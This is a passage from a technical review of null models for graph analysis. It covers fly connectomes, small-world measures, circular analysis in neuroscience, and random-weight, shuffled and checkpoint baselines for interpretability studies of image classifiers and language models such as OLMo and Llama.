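| Trained on the fly's wiring | Uniform | 5 | +0.184 | +1.206 |
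| Trained on the fly's wiring | Uniform | 10 | +0.058 | +0.640 |
| Shared random | Uniform | 5 | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Shared random | Uniform | 10 | −0.002 | +0.020 |
| Shared random | Degree-preserving | 5 | +0.0003 | −0.011 |
| Shared random | Degree-preserving | 10 | −0.002 | −0.009 |

The shared initialization removed the loss gap, and the degree-preserving null removed the remaining activity gap. Five independently rewired graphs gave similar results, with average differences of +0.002 in loss and −0.011 in activity after five steps. Dhiman concludes that the apparent advantage came from the initialization and the weak null.

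The initialization mattered much more than the change of null. It had reduced the activity gap after five steps by 97%, from 1.206 to 0.032, before Dhiman changed the null.

The degree-preserving graphs were also poorly mixed. Dhiman made 250,000 successful swaps per graph, or about 0.17 per edge. Each swap moves two edges, so at most a third of the edges could have moved, and because random selection picks some edges repeatedly, only about 28% of the eligible edges would have. Dhiman acknowledges that the null remains partly correlated with the original. It still has about 70% of the fly's wiring, so a tie with the original is weak evidence that the wiring has no effect.

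This problem does not affect the finding about loss, because the uniform random graph shares almost no edges with the fly's graph and did just as well once both networks started from the same weights.

The short training is a more serious limitation. The decoder has to predict the cosine and sine of the direction. If the loss is the average squared error over the two numbers, as is usual, a decoder that always answered zero would have a loss of 0.5. In the comparison with the five rewired graphs, both kinds of network had a loss of about 0.516 after five steps, so they may have tied because neither had learned anything yet. The experiment is strong evidence that the first comparison was unsound, but little evidence about whether the fly's wiring would help in a full training run.

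### What degrees explain in a larval brain, and what they do not

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, used better-mixed nulls on a smaller brain, that of a fly larva. Therianos simulated 2,825 neurons joined by 109,438 connections, with no training. The main null consisted of 1,000 graphs, each made with about ten swaps per edge, that kept every neuron's in-degree, out-degree and total outgoing weight. Another 1,000 graphs also kept the number of edges between each pair of 18 cell classes.

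| Response | Real wiring | Null with classes | Null with degrees and outgoing weight | Unstructured random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step amplification, relative to long-run gain | 1.325 | not stated | 1.309 | 2.079 |
| Independent dimensions of activity under full input | 2,426 | not stated | within 1% of real | 1,503 |
| Share of neurons active under sparse input | 20% | 39% | 67% | 100% |
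| Share of the four leading driving modes in the mushroom body | 44% | not stated | 21% | not stated |

Degrees and weights explain most of how strongly the network responds and how many independent patterns of activity it supports. The null matches the real network's amplification partly because fixing each neuron's outgoing weight also limits how much the network can amplify. But when only eight independent inputs drove the network, activity in the real wiring had 37% more dimensions than in the null.

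Degrees and weights explain much less about where activity goes. Under sparse input, the share of active neurons is 80 percentage points lower in the real network than in the unstructured one. Degrees and weights account for 33 of those points, cell classes for 28, and some finer arrangement for the other 19. The effect of this finer arrangement is greatest in the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning. Under the null that keeps classes, 95% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's most numerous neurons, are active, compared with 6.5% in the real wiring. The mushroom body also has an unusually large share of the leading driving modes, the patterns that show which neurons most influence the network's dominant dynamics.

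The nulls do not quite establish Therianos's claim that both results are due to the exact placement of synapses. None of them preserved each neuron's total incoming weight, and when Therianos restored it in a rewired graph, about 37% of the confinement returned, though in a partly different set of neurons. The nulls also ignored distance, and 18 classes is a coarse division. In Kopel's data, preserving broad classes left a difference between the null and the data that preserving cell types removed. The safer conclusion is that the confinement requires something finer than these 18 classes.

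The results for the fly larva are compatible with Dhiman's. In the fair comparisons, Dhiman measured loss and average activity. These are overall responses, the kind that degrees and weights largely explain in the larva. Dhiman did not measure where the activity went.

Therianos also withdrew two findings that had seemed to pass. The lateral horn, a centre for smell, differed from the null by almost 19 standard deviations in its share of the leading driven mode. But 5% of random sets with the same number of neurons differed by more than 42 standard deviations. Randomizing the wiring had not tested whether the choice of neurons mattered. The other finding was that the exact wiring into the mushroom body makes smell signals more varied. On the best of three random seeds, the real wiring produced more varied signals than all 30 rewired versions, but averaged over the seeds, it was only 0.66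 standard deviations above the rewired average.

### Small worlds measured against a lattice

Some claims, such as the claim that a network is a small world, need a different kind of reference graph as well as a stricter null. A small world should be nearly as clustered as a lattice, in which every node connects to its nearest neighbours, and have paths nearly as short as a random graph's. The usual index compares both properties with random graphs. Almost any graph is more clustered than a large, sparse random one, so a network can score highly on this index even if it is much less clustered than a lattice.

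Telesford, Joyce and colleagues (2011), in *The Ubiquity of Small-World Networks*, demonstrated this by rewiring a lattice of 1,000 nodes step by step. The usual index stayed above 1 until the graph was completely random. The team proposed a measure that uses a separate reference for each property:

ω = L_rand/L − C/C_latt.

Here L_rand is the average path length in random graphs with the same degrees. C_latt is the clustering of a lattice-like graph, made by accepting only swaps that move edges closer to a lattice arrangement. Values near 0 indicate a small world, values near 1 a random graph, and values near −1 a lattice.

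Fardet, Giannakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Revising clustering and small-worldness in brain networks*, used another measure, small-world propensity, and extended it to edges with weights and directions:

SWP = 1 − √((Δ_C² + Δ_L²)/2).

Δ_C is the difference in clustering between the lattice and the network, divided by the difference in clustering between the lattice and the random graph. Δ_L is the difference in path length between the network and the random graph, divided by the difference in path length between the lattice and the random graph. Both must lie between 0 and 1. By convention, a network counts as small-world if its small-world propensity is above 0.6, a cut-off that Fardet and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

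Suppose a graph has a clustering coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.01 in a random graph and 0.67 in a lattice, and its paths are as short as the random graph's. The usual index is 5, which would clearly classify the graph as a small world. But ω is 0.93 and SWP is 0.34, so both newer measures place it close to a random graph.

Fardet and colleagues calculated SWP for four nervous systems. All four passed when the researchers ignored connection directions, but two failed when the measure included both weights and directions.

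| Network | Nodes | Directed, weighted SWP |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm, chemical synapses | 302 neurons | Below 0.6 |
| Mouse | 426 brain regions | Below 0.5 |
| Fruit fly, central brain | 2,349 groups of neurons | Above 0.6 |
| Tadpole of the sea squirt *Ciona* | 222 cells | Above 0.6 |

The worm and mouse networks had much less clustering than their lattices and longer paths than their random graphs. The worm also has a network of electrical connections, which does pass, and it is unclear whether to combine the worm's two networks.

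These results make it hard to call small-worldness a universal property of nervous systems, but they aren't a fair ranking of the species, since the nodes range from single cells to whole brain regions. The lattice is also a very demanding benchmark, because it gives all nodes nearly equal degrees and puts the heaviest weights between the closest neighbours. A network with strong hubs might be unable to match the lattice's clustering however its edges were arranged. Telesford and colleagues use a lattice that avoids part of this problem by keeping the original network's degrees.

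A directed version is unsuitable for most attention graphs. Fardet and colleagues had to restrict three of their networks to nodes that can all reach one another. In a language model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, no two tokens can reach each other, so the same restriction would leave a single token.

### Rediscovering what the field already knew

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many brain-network studies present known facts as new discoveries because they test against nulls that omit those facts. Small-worldness is one of the paper's main examples.

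Neuroscientists already know that the cortex's sensory and motor areas form modules and that its association areas have unusually many connections. A researcher proposes another feature, such as small-world structure or a rich club, and compares the brain with random graphs that keep the degrees but not the modules. Modules contain many triangles, so the brain will almost always have more clustering than the null. The researcher then reports small-world structure as an additional finding, although it describes the same triangles as the modules. Rubinov calls this a circular analysis because the test was almost certain to succeed from the start.

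In a simulated example, Rubinov constructed a small network with modules and hubs, and measured how densely the nodes that are easiest to control connect to one another. The value, 3.02, was significantly higher than in random graphs that kept only the degrees (median 2.72, p < 0.01), but not significantly higher than in random graphs that also kept the modules (median 3.00, p = 0.36).

Rubinov had found something similar in real data. In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (2016), he generated networks that preserved both the modules and the hubs of measured brains. Rich clubs and hierarchies of modules appeared in these networks as by-products. Wiring cost alone did not adequately explain the modules. Milisav and colleagues identified their weighted rich clubs using a null that preserved node strengths but not modules.

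To estimate how common the problem is, Rubinov examined 235 articles published in ten journals between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 61% used at least one such network model. Within that group, 56% contained at least one circular analysis (uncertainty interval 48% to 64%), and another 10% were unclear. Applying the same percentages to 11,395 articles from 2013 to 2022 gives more than 3,000 affected studies.

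The extrapolation assumes that ten mostly prominent journals resemble the rest of the field. The 56% also depends on one person's judgement of which features were redundant with others. An article counts even if the circular analysis was a side issue, since Rubinov did not assess how many main conclusions would change. The estimate is good evidence that weak nulls are common, but not that 3,000 papers are wrong.

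The argument is harder to apply to language models, because it requires agreement on what is already known. Rubinov draws on evidence from outside the network analysis about how brains develop and evolve. For a language model, the architecture provides some equivalent knowledge, such as which layers exist and which components can influence which others. Researchers have much less independent evidence about modules or hubs, so it is often unclear which of two overlapping features should go into the null and which is the new claim.

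### When the null preserves too much

A null can preserve so much of the original graph that the test is certain to fail. In the six-node example, 54 graphs have the same degrees as the two triangles joined by a bridge. If the null also keeps the number of edges within each group of three nodes and between the two groups, only the original graph remains, because three edges among three nodes always form a triangle and the degrees determine where the bridge goes. The graph's clustering of 0.78 then matches the null, but this does not show that the clustering is unremarkable, because no other outcome was possible.

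In larger graphs, the same problem appears as a smaller difference between the real graph and the null. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares real and rewired connections in a model of the fly's mushroom body. An ordinary null swapped connections between any neurons, and a spatial null moved them only among each neuron's 20 nearest neighbours. Across different settings of the model, the effects of the wiring ranked almost identically under the two nulls, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But the effect was smaller under the spatial null, which kept twice as many of the real edges. When an effect shrinks under a stricter null, the reason may be that the null graphs are closer to the original, rather than that the added property explains part of the effect.

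A null that sounds stricter may not preserve the property it is named for. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) uses human brain networks as fixed circuits for a prediction task. One of its nulls, which recent studies adopted as a strict control, sorts the weights to match each node's strength. This null reproduced the real strengths less accurately than simulated annealing did (0.876 against 0.9998, where 1 is perfect). It also tied heavy weights to strong nodes far more tightly than real brains do, with a correlation of 0.987 instead of 0.437. Weight placement accounted for 79% of the apparent effect of wiring with this null, 77% with the annealed one and 40% with the degree-preserving one.

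The hardest problem is when the preserved property is itself an effect of the process under study. Suppose training gives a few neurons many strong connections, and these hubs in turn produce clustering. A degree-preserving null would contain the same hubs and about the same clustering. The researcher could correctly report that the clustering does not exceed what the degrees produce, but would be wrong to conclude that training did not create it. Statisticians have the same difficulty when they adjust for a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect.

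Classes can raise this problem too. Biologists define many fly cell types partly by their connections, so a null that keeps the connections between types may already contain some of the structure being tested. Kopel's result shows that cell types are enough to describe the slow mixing, but not why neurons of those types connect as they do. The danger is greater if a researcher finds modules in a language model by clustering its weights and then uses the same modules as the classes in the null.

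Rubinov defends strong nulls against the objection that they prevent discoveries, arguing that they prevent false ones, that new findings should become harder to make as knowledge grows, and that failing to reject a strong null can itself be useful. This defense works if the preserved features have independent support and the null still allows a different result. It does not help when the null allows only a handful of possible graphs, or when it preserves an effect of the process the researcher wants to detect.

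### A rule for choosing

A null should preserve whatever could produce the result without the proposed mechanism, and randomize whatever the mechanism is supposed to produce. The right null therefore depends on the wording of the claim.

| Claim | Keep | Randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Training created the hubs | Architecture, data and analysis | The learned weights, and with them the degrees |
| The weight graph is more clustered than its hubs imply | Layers, degrees and strengths | Which nodes connect |
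| The model has modules that its layers do not explain | Degrees and the number of edges between layers | Connections within each pair of layers |
| Attention links related tokens, not just nearby ones | Degrees and distances between tokens | Which tokens connect at each distance |

The claim about training needs a null made by changing the model's weights, while the other three can use swaps.

A property belongs in the null if there is evidence for it from outside the graph, such as the known order of a model's layers. If this is uncertain, the researcher should run the test with and without the property and report both results. For example, *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether a fly's wiring is a better starting point for simulated evolution than randomized wiring, and the outcome changed when the null accounted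 for the boundary between sensory and motor neurons.

Before interpreting a failure to reject the null, the researcher should check that the null model leaves enough freedom for its graphs to differ from the original. One check is to measure the share of original edges that remain in the null graphs after thorough mixing. A more direct check is to take a null graph, add clusters of the size the claim describes, and run the whole test on it. If the test misses the added clusters, its failure to find any in the real network is not evidence that they are absent.

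## Null models for a trained network

Researchers can alter a trained network in ways they can't alter a brain. They can build an untrained copy, shuffle the learned weights, reset part of the model, or load a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). They then repeat the whole analysis on the resulting network.

### What each null tests

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
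|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture, inputs and analysis | Is training needed at all? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Also what the model learned about single tokens | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Each layer's mix of large and small weights | Does it matter which neurons the large weights join? |
| One block reinitialized | Everything the rest of the model learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
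| Earlier checkpoint | The training run up to that point | When did the structure appear? |
| Random rotation of activations | Total variance and distances between activations | Are the individual coordinates special? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the set of labels | Could the analysis fit meaningless labels? |
| Shuffled tokens | The trained weights and each text's words | Does word order matter? |

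*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of these nulls and notes that several require no more compute than running the inputs through the model once.

"Random weights" can mean several things. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings in its untrained models and randomizes only the transformer's repeated blocks. One version draws the weight matrices from a normal distribution but leaves the normalization gains, which rescale the inputs to each block's components, at 1. Another draws the gains from the same distribution too. With the usual standard deviation of 0.02, a typical gain is about 0.02, so those inputs are about 50 times smaller. Two studies could both compare a model with "an untrained copy" and get different answers, so each should state which weights it randomized and how.

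The number of random draws also limits the conclusion. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a dictionary, the set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, to detect the effect of fine-tuning. The method still detected the effect when a random dictionary replaced the trained one (z = −16.4), so it does not need the trained dictionary. Showing that the choice of directions makes no difference would require testing many random dictionaries, which the study did not do.

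An untrained copy of a network is not quite a null in the statistical sense. In a permutation test, the shuffled data would be as likely as the real data if the null hypothesis were true. But nobody seriously believes that trained weights are a draw from the initial distribution, so we learn nothing new by rejecting that hypothesis. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brain responses, therefore calls its random-weight models a matched reference. The difference between the trained and random-weight models shows how much training adds to what the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout already provide, and the size of that difference is more informative than its p-value.

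Shuffling the trained weights helps explain why a trained network differs from its untrained copy. Training often makes some weights much larger than others, and this alone can give some neurons more influence. If hubs are absent from the untrained copy but still appear after shuffling, training produced them only by making the weights uneven. If shuffling removes the hubs, the arrangement of the weights matters too.

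Reinitializing one block is harder to interpret because the later blocks then receive inputs unlike any in training. A change measured downstream may reflect general damage, so it is cleanest to measure at the output of the reinitialized block.

Shuffling labels can mean shuffling them only for the analysis, which tests whether a classifier trained on the activations could fit any labels. It can also mean shuffling them before the network itself is trained, which tests whether the structure depends on learning something meaningful.

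### Fitting graph nulls to a layered network

Graph null models remain useful for claims about how connections are arranged, but they must be adapted. In a standard dense network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the adjacent layers. If each layer has 256 neurons, every neuron in a middle layer has 512 edges. Edges between two layers can't be swapped, because every possible edge already exists. A null model that preserves degrees therefore leaves the whole graph unchanged, and only the weights can be randomized.

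Thresholding the weights makes node degrees uneven and edge swaps possible. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), for example, keeps the top 10% of a recurrent network's weights by absolute value before calculating modularity and small-worldness. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) instead randomly permutes the weight matrix and divides the network's clustering and path length by their values in the permuted matrix. Like other weight shuffles, this does not preserve each neuron's strength.

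Choosing a null model also means deciding how to handle the signs of weights, since an excitatory weight of 0.5 and an inhibitory weight of −0.5 have opposite effects. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) calculates modularity separately for positive and negative weights. For the positive weights, the expected weight from neuron i to neuron j is i's total positive outgoing weight times j's total positive incoming weight, divided by the network's total positive weight. The final score is the excess of positive weight inside modules minus the excess of negative weight there.

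In a layered network, each swap must involve two edges between the same pair of layers. Suppose edge A→B runs from layer 1 to layer 2 and C→D runs from layer 3 to layer 4. Swapping their targets would create an edge from layer 1 to layer 4 and another running backwards from layer 3 to layer 2, neither of which the architecture allows. The null would then contain shortcuts that the trained network could not have, so the real network's paths would seem unusually long.

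Clustering is not a useful measure for a graph whose edges join only adjacent layers. Two neighbours of a neuron are either in the same layer or two layers apart, so they can't be joined and triangles are impossible. Clustering is therefore zero in the real graph and in every null that respects the layers, and the small-world index is undefined because it would require dividing zero by zero. Joining neurons in the same layer whenever they share an input doesn't solve the problem, because any three neurons with one shared input then form a triangle automatically, much as shared neighbours create triangles in a correlation graph. Measures that make sense for layers, such as how well the graph divides into groups, are a better choice. Recurrent networks, and graphs with connections that skip a layer, can have triangles.

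The weights are partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the weight graph but not the network's output. A threshold might then keep all the neuron's incoming edges and none of its outgoing ones. Rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard size before building the graph removes this ambiguity.

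The residual stream, the list of numbers that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to, has a similar problem. In many transformers, the residual stream can be rotated and the surrounding weights adjusted so that the model's output stays exactly the same but the correlations between coordinates change. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates with a correlation of 0.6, so an edge appears in the graph although the model still computes the same thing.

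Rotating the activations at random and rebuilding the graph tests whether the original coordinates are special. Every rotation produces a valid correlation matrix, so this null respects the limits that two correlations place on a third. If the original graph has no more community structure than the rotated ones, its communities are little evidence about individual coordinates. Training could still make some coordinates special, since normalization gains and common optimizers treat each one separately. The problem of arbitrary coordinates is smaller for neurons inside a block, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change what the network computes.

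### Clusters in the weights of image networks

Filan and colleagues applied two of these nulls, fresh random weights and weights shuffled within each layer, to the weight graphs of image classifiers. They searched each network for its best division into 12 groups and scored that division with the normalized cut, or n-cut. To compute it, they divided the weight of the edges leaving each group by the total strength of the group's neurons, then added the 12 results. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of edge weight that leaves a group.

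The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons, or with a penalty on large weights, based on their absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). The team measured the networks before and after pruning, which removed the smallest 90% of the weights. They compared each trained network with 50 shuffled copies. The untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

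| Training | Pruned | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
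| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

The choice of null matters for the unpruned networks trained with an L1 penalty. They are clearly more clustered than untrained networks but much less clustered than shuffled versions of themselves. Training with this penalty leaves few sizeable weights, and shuffling them probably creates many small, nearly separate pieces. The uneven weights would then more than account for the clustering, and the actual arrangement of the weights reduces it.

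Even the most clustered networks in the table are far from modular in the everyday sense. An n-cut of 8.34 means that, on average, about 70% of a group's edge weight goes to other groups, compared with 86% in an untrained network.

Other architectures gave mixed results. None of the 40 small convolutional networks was more clustered than all its shuffles after pruning, although all ten trained with an L2 penalty had been before pruning. Among larger convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images, those with both dropout and pruning usually passed, and most others failed. All six networks trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles.

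Some of those six differences are tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, and its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gap is about 60 standard deviations but only 1.4% of the n-cut. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Shuffling within layers keeps the architecture, which is built from parallel branches, and each layer's mix of weights, so these two account for nearly all of Inception's clustering.

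The result also depends on the number of groups. Most of the pruned MNIST-style networks still passed with four, seven or ten groups, but none of the 40 passed with two.

### Pruning, random labels and a task with two halves

Pruning might produce clusters simply through its choice of which connections to remove. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study, introduced a stricter null that shuffles only the non-zero weights, so every copy keeps the same connections. Filan and colleagues repeated the test and found that these copies were more clustered than ordinary shuffles but less clustered than the trained networks. The pattern of surviving connections therefore explains part of the clustering, and the placement of large and small weights among those connections explains a further part.

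The stricter shuffle also keeps each neuron's degree, which an ordinary shuffle of a pruned network does not. This matters for MNIST, where the pixels at the image's edge are nearly always black and their weights barely change during training. Pruning can remove most of those weights, while an ordinary shuffle spreads connections across all the pixels. Neither shuffle preserves neuron strength, so a few neurons with heavy connections could still explain some of what remains.

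Filan and colleagues used random labels to test whether training updates produce clusters automatically. They trained networks on images of pure noise with randomly assigned digits as labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and became no more clustered than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the ten networks without dropout memorized every label, and all ten were more clustered than every one of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles.

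Networks trained on random labels were about as clustered as networks that learned real digits. Clusters in the weights therefore suggest that a network has fitted its training data, but they are poor evidence that it has split the task into meaningful parts, since a task with random labels has no such parts.

The method does respond to a task with a known division into parts. In one dataset, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. In a control version, both digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. After pruning, the networks that added were 0.72 below their shuffles on average, and the control networks were 0.11 below. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the difference between the two groups was much smaller (0.41 and 0.35 below).

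### Whether the clusters do anything

Later work by the same group, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the clusters have separate functions. The researchers built graphs from weights or from correlations between activations, divided them into clusters, and split each cluster by layer. They then switched off each piece and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from switching off each of 19 random groups of neurons of the same size in the same layer. This null model keeps the trained network fixed and randomizes only which neurons are grouped together.

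Highly important pieces were more common than highly important random groups in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, though only slightly in some. The average piece did not look special, and its measured effect was below 1, the value meant to represent equality with random groups, in 13 of the 20 combinations.

But that measure is biased downward. It averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the accuracy lost by switching off one piece and μ is the average loss for random groups. If half the pieces cause no loss and half cause a loss of 2μ, their average loss equals that of random groups, but the measure is 0.67. The values below 1 therefore do not show that typical clusters matter less than random groups. The count of highly important pieces is more reliable.

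Hod and colleagues also found that a single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that a cluster's neurons respond to related visual features. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes, such as one digit or one kind of object.

The modules found in a network also depend on how similarity between neurons is defined. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped neurons either by how they respond to inputs or by how they affect the output. Methods of the same type usually agreed on the groups, but there was little agreement between the two types. Anyone claiming that a network "has modules" should therefore state whether the neurons were grouped by their responses or their effects.

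Dropout greatly increased modularity in their networks, as it had increased clustering in the weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) offers a possible reason. Noise that grows with a neuron's activity pushed deep nonlinear networks towards modular connections. Dropout noise also grows with activity, since switching off a very active neuron changes more than switching off a quiet one.

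Researchers can also train networks directly for modularity. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) does this on small problems, with slightly worse performance. These networks are useful for checking a null model, because a test that finds no modules in a network trained to have them is too weak to support much of a conclusion about an ordinary one.

### Communities in an untrained language model

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the untrained-network null to a full-sized language model, OLMo 3 7B, whose public checkpoints include the random weights at step 0. They compared these weights with checkpoints at 471,000 steps and at 1.41 million steps, the end of pretraining. They also studied finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

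The study ran 1,000 text samples through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, just before each attention and processing step. At each point, it correlated all 4,096 coordinates (2,560 in Gemma) with one another, kept each coordinate's 20 strongest correlations as the edges of a graph, and divided the graph into communities. Every model, including untrained OLMo, had between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

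Finding communities in the untrained network is not surprising in itself. With 1,000 samples, even unrelated coordinates have chance correlations, and the 20 strongest for each coordinate would be about 0.09 or more. Keeping a fixed number of edges per node means the graph always has edges to divide.

The more interesting test was whether the communities relate to what each layer does. For every layer, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the Jacobian, a matrix J that gives how much each output coordinate changes when an input coordinate changes slightly. They then averaged J over each pair of communities:

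K = C_outᵀ J C_in,

where each column of C_in or C_out stands for one community and has the entry 1/√n for each of its n members and 0 elsewhere. The share of the Jacobian that the communities capture is

‖C_out K C_inᵀ‖² / ‖J‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The null was 100 random divisions of the coordinates into groups of the same sizes.

In untrained OLMo, the real communities captured more than the random ones in all 32 layers, with a median z of 19.2, the largest effect for any model or checkpoint. Without the step 0 checkpoint, the same result in a trained model would have looked like evidence that training organizes the residual stream into functional groups. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the result is partly a product of the architecture, and recommend that studies of activation graphs report an untrained baseline whenever they can.

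The skip connection may explain much of the real communities' advantage over random groups. Each block adds its result to the residual stream, and an untrained block adds little, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix and the communities before and after it are probably similar. If 20 equal communities stayed exactly the same, they would capture 20/4,096 of an identity matrix, or 0.49%. Random groups drawn separately for input and output would capture about 0.027%, roughly an eighteenth as much. The real communities would then capture far more just because the block passes its input along. Using the same random groups for input and output would remove this advantage and make a stricter null.

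### A coupling that appeared during training

A second result was absent at step 0. Fernando and Guitchounts used the participation coefficient to find boundary units, which are coordinates whose edges are spread over several communities. They compared how much the layer amplifies the 10% of coordinates with the highest participation and the 10% with the lowest, measuring each coordinate's amplification by the size of its column in the Jacobian.

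In untrained OLMo, the amplification of boundary units did not differ significantly in any layer. Boundary units were significantly more amplified in 14 of 32 layers at 471,000 steps and in 24 by the end of training. The median difference was modest, at 0.12 standard deviations at the intermediate checkpoint and 0.25 at the end. In Llama, boundary units were significantly more amplified in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, they were more amplified in four of 42 layers but less amplified in 13.

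The number of layers depends heavily on how the communities are found:

| Method of finding communities | OLMo, step 0 | OLMo, 471,000 steps | OLMo, 1.41 million steps | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Leiden, resolution 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Leiden, resolution 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Leiden CPM (main method) | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |

Every method gives zero layers at the start of training and more later, so we can be fairly confident that the coupling grows with training. The figure of 24 layers comes from one method, which Fernando and Guitchounts chose because its communities were stable, whereas InfoMap would have given four.

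The untrained network at step 0 is also an easy comparison for this claim. Its random weights treat all coordinates alike, so the columns of its Jacobian differ mostly by chance and participation has little to predict. Training makes the coordinates unequal in many ways. Boundary units might be more amplified because they bridge communities, or because they have strong connections overall. The significance test shuffled coordinates without preserving their strength, so it can't separate these explanations. Comparing boundary units with other units of equal strength would be a harder test.

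Fernando and Guitchounts sorted several other findings in the same way. In the table below, "symmetry" is the overlap between a layer's main input and output directions. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. "Effective rank" is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change to the first layer's input can still affect the last layer's output.

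| Property of OLMo | Step 0 | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of late layers | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Symmetry of middle layers | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Match between one layer's main outputs and the next layer's main inputs | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Effective rank across all layers | about 326 | about 42 |
| Layers where boundary units are more amplified | 0 | 24 |

The near-symmetry of the late layers therefore comes mostly from the architecture, while the drop in effective rank comes from training. The calculation across layers kept only 512 directions, so the untrained value may be too low and the true drop may be larger.

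The researchers also used matrix nulls to find the source of this bottleneck. They split each trained Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which they could change separately. In Llama, the effective rank was 7.1 with the real remainder and 216 with a random one of the same total size. The bottleneck therefore comes from the remainder's structure, not its size. When they kept that structure but put it in a random basis, Llama's effective rank was 16.5, so most of the bottleneck survived. The same change removed most of the bottleneck in OLMo.

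Fernando and Guitchounts calculated all these Jacobians by passing the last token's activations through each block with no other tokens to attend to. The communities came from full texts, so the Jacobians leave out part of the processing that shaped the graphs. The step-0 network is also only one draw of random weights. Comparing its communities with 100 random divisions shows how unusual they are for that network, but not how much the result would vary between untrained networks.

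### Beating a random network is a low bar

Methods other than sparse autoencoders can also give plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which saliency maps, probes and circuit searches did so. The paper applies its random-weights test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Each test used 100 randomized networks.

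| Property | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All layers better | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | All layers better | Only middle layers better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | Better even before the first block | Clearly better by the final layers |

A random network can support a good sentiment probe because it still gives different words different activations, and the probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. The probe's accuracy shows that the information needed to predict sentiment is available in the activations, but not that the network computed sentiment.

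The place-name test used a different null, with random blocks but trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The final trained layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. But most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings, and a reader comparing the results with random guessing would have credited it to the layers.

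A layer can contain the information even if it fails to beat the random networks. Much of the part-of-speech information is in the tokens and survives processing by a random network. For sentiment, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a test with a larger sample might detect it.

Some findings hold up well when compared with an untrained network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for readable features and repeated the search on untrained copies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained ones 0.60 to 0.68. The untrained copies produced no coherent features that respond to a single concept. Even so, 36% to 52% of each trained model's advantage over chance was present without training, which the study attributes to similarities between embeddings that random layers pass along.

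*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that passing a test against a random network is a low bar. A random network can't do the task, so it is a weak baseline for most serious claims. For a graph, passing the test shows that training made a difference, but hubs could still come from token position or a few extreme activations that only the trained model has, and each of those explanations needs its own null model.

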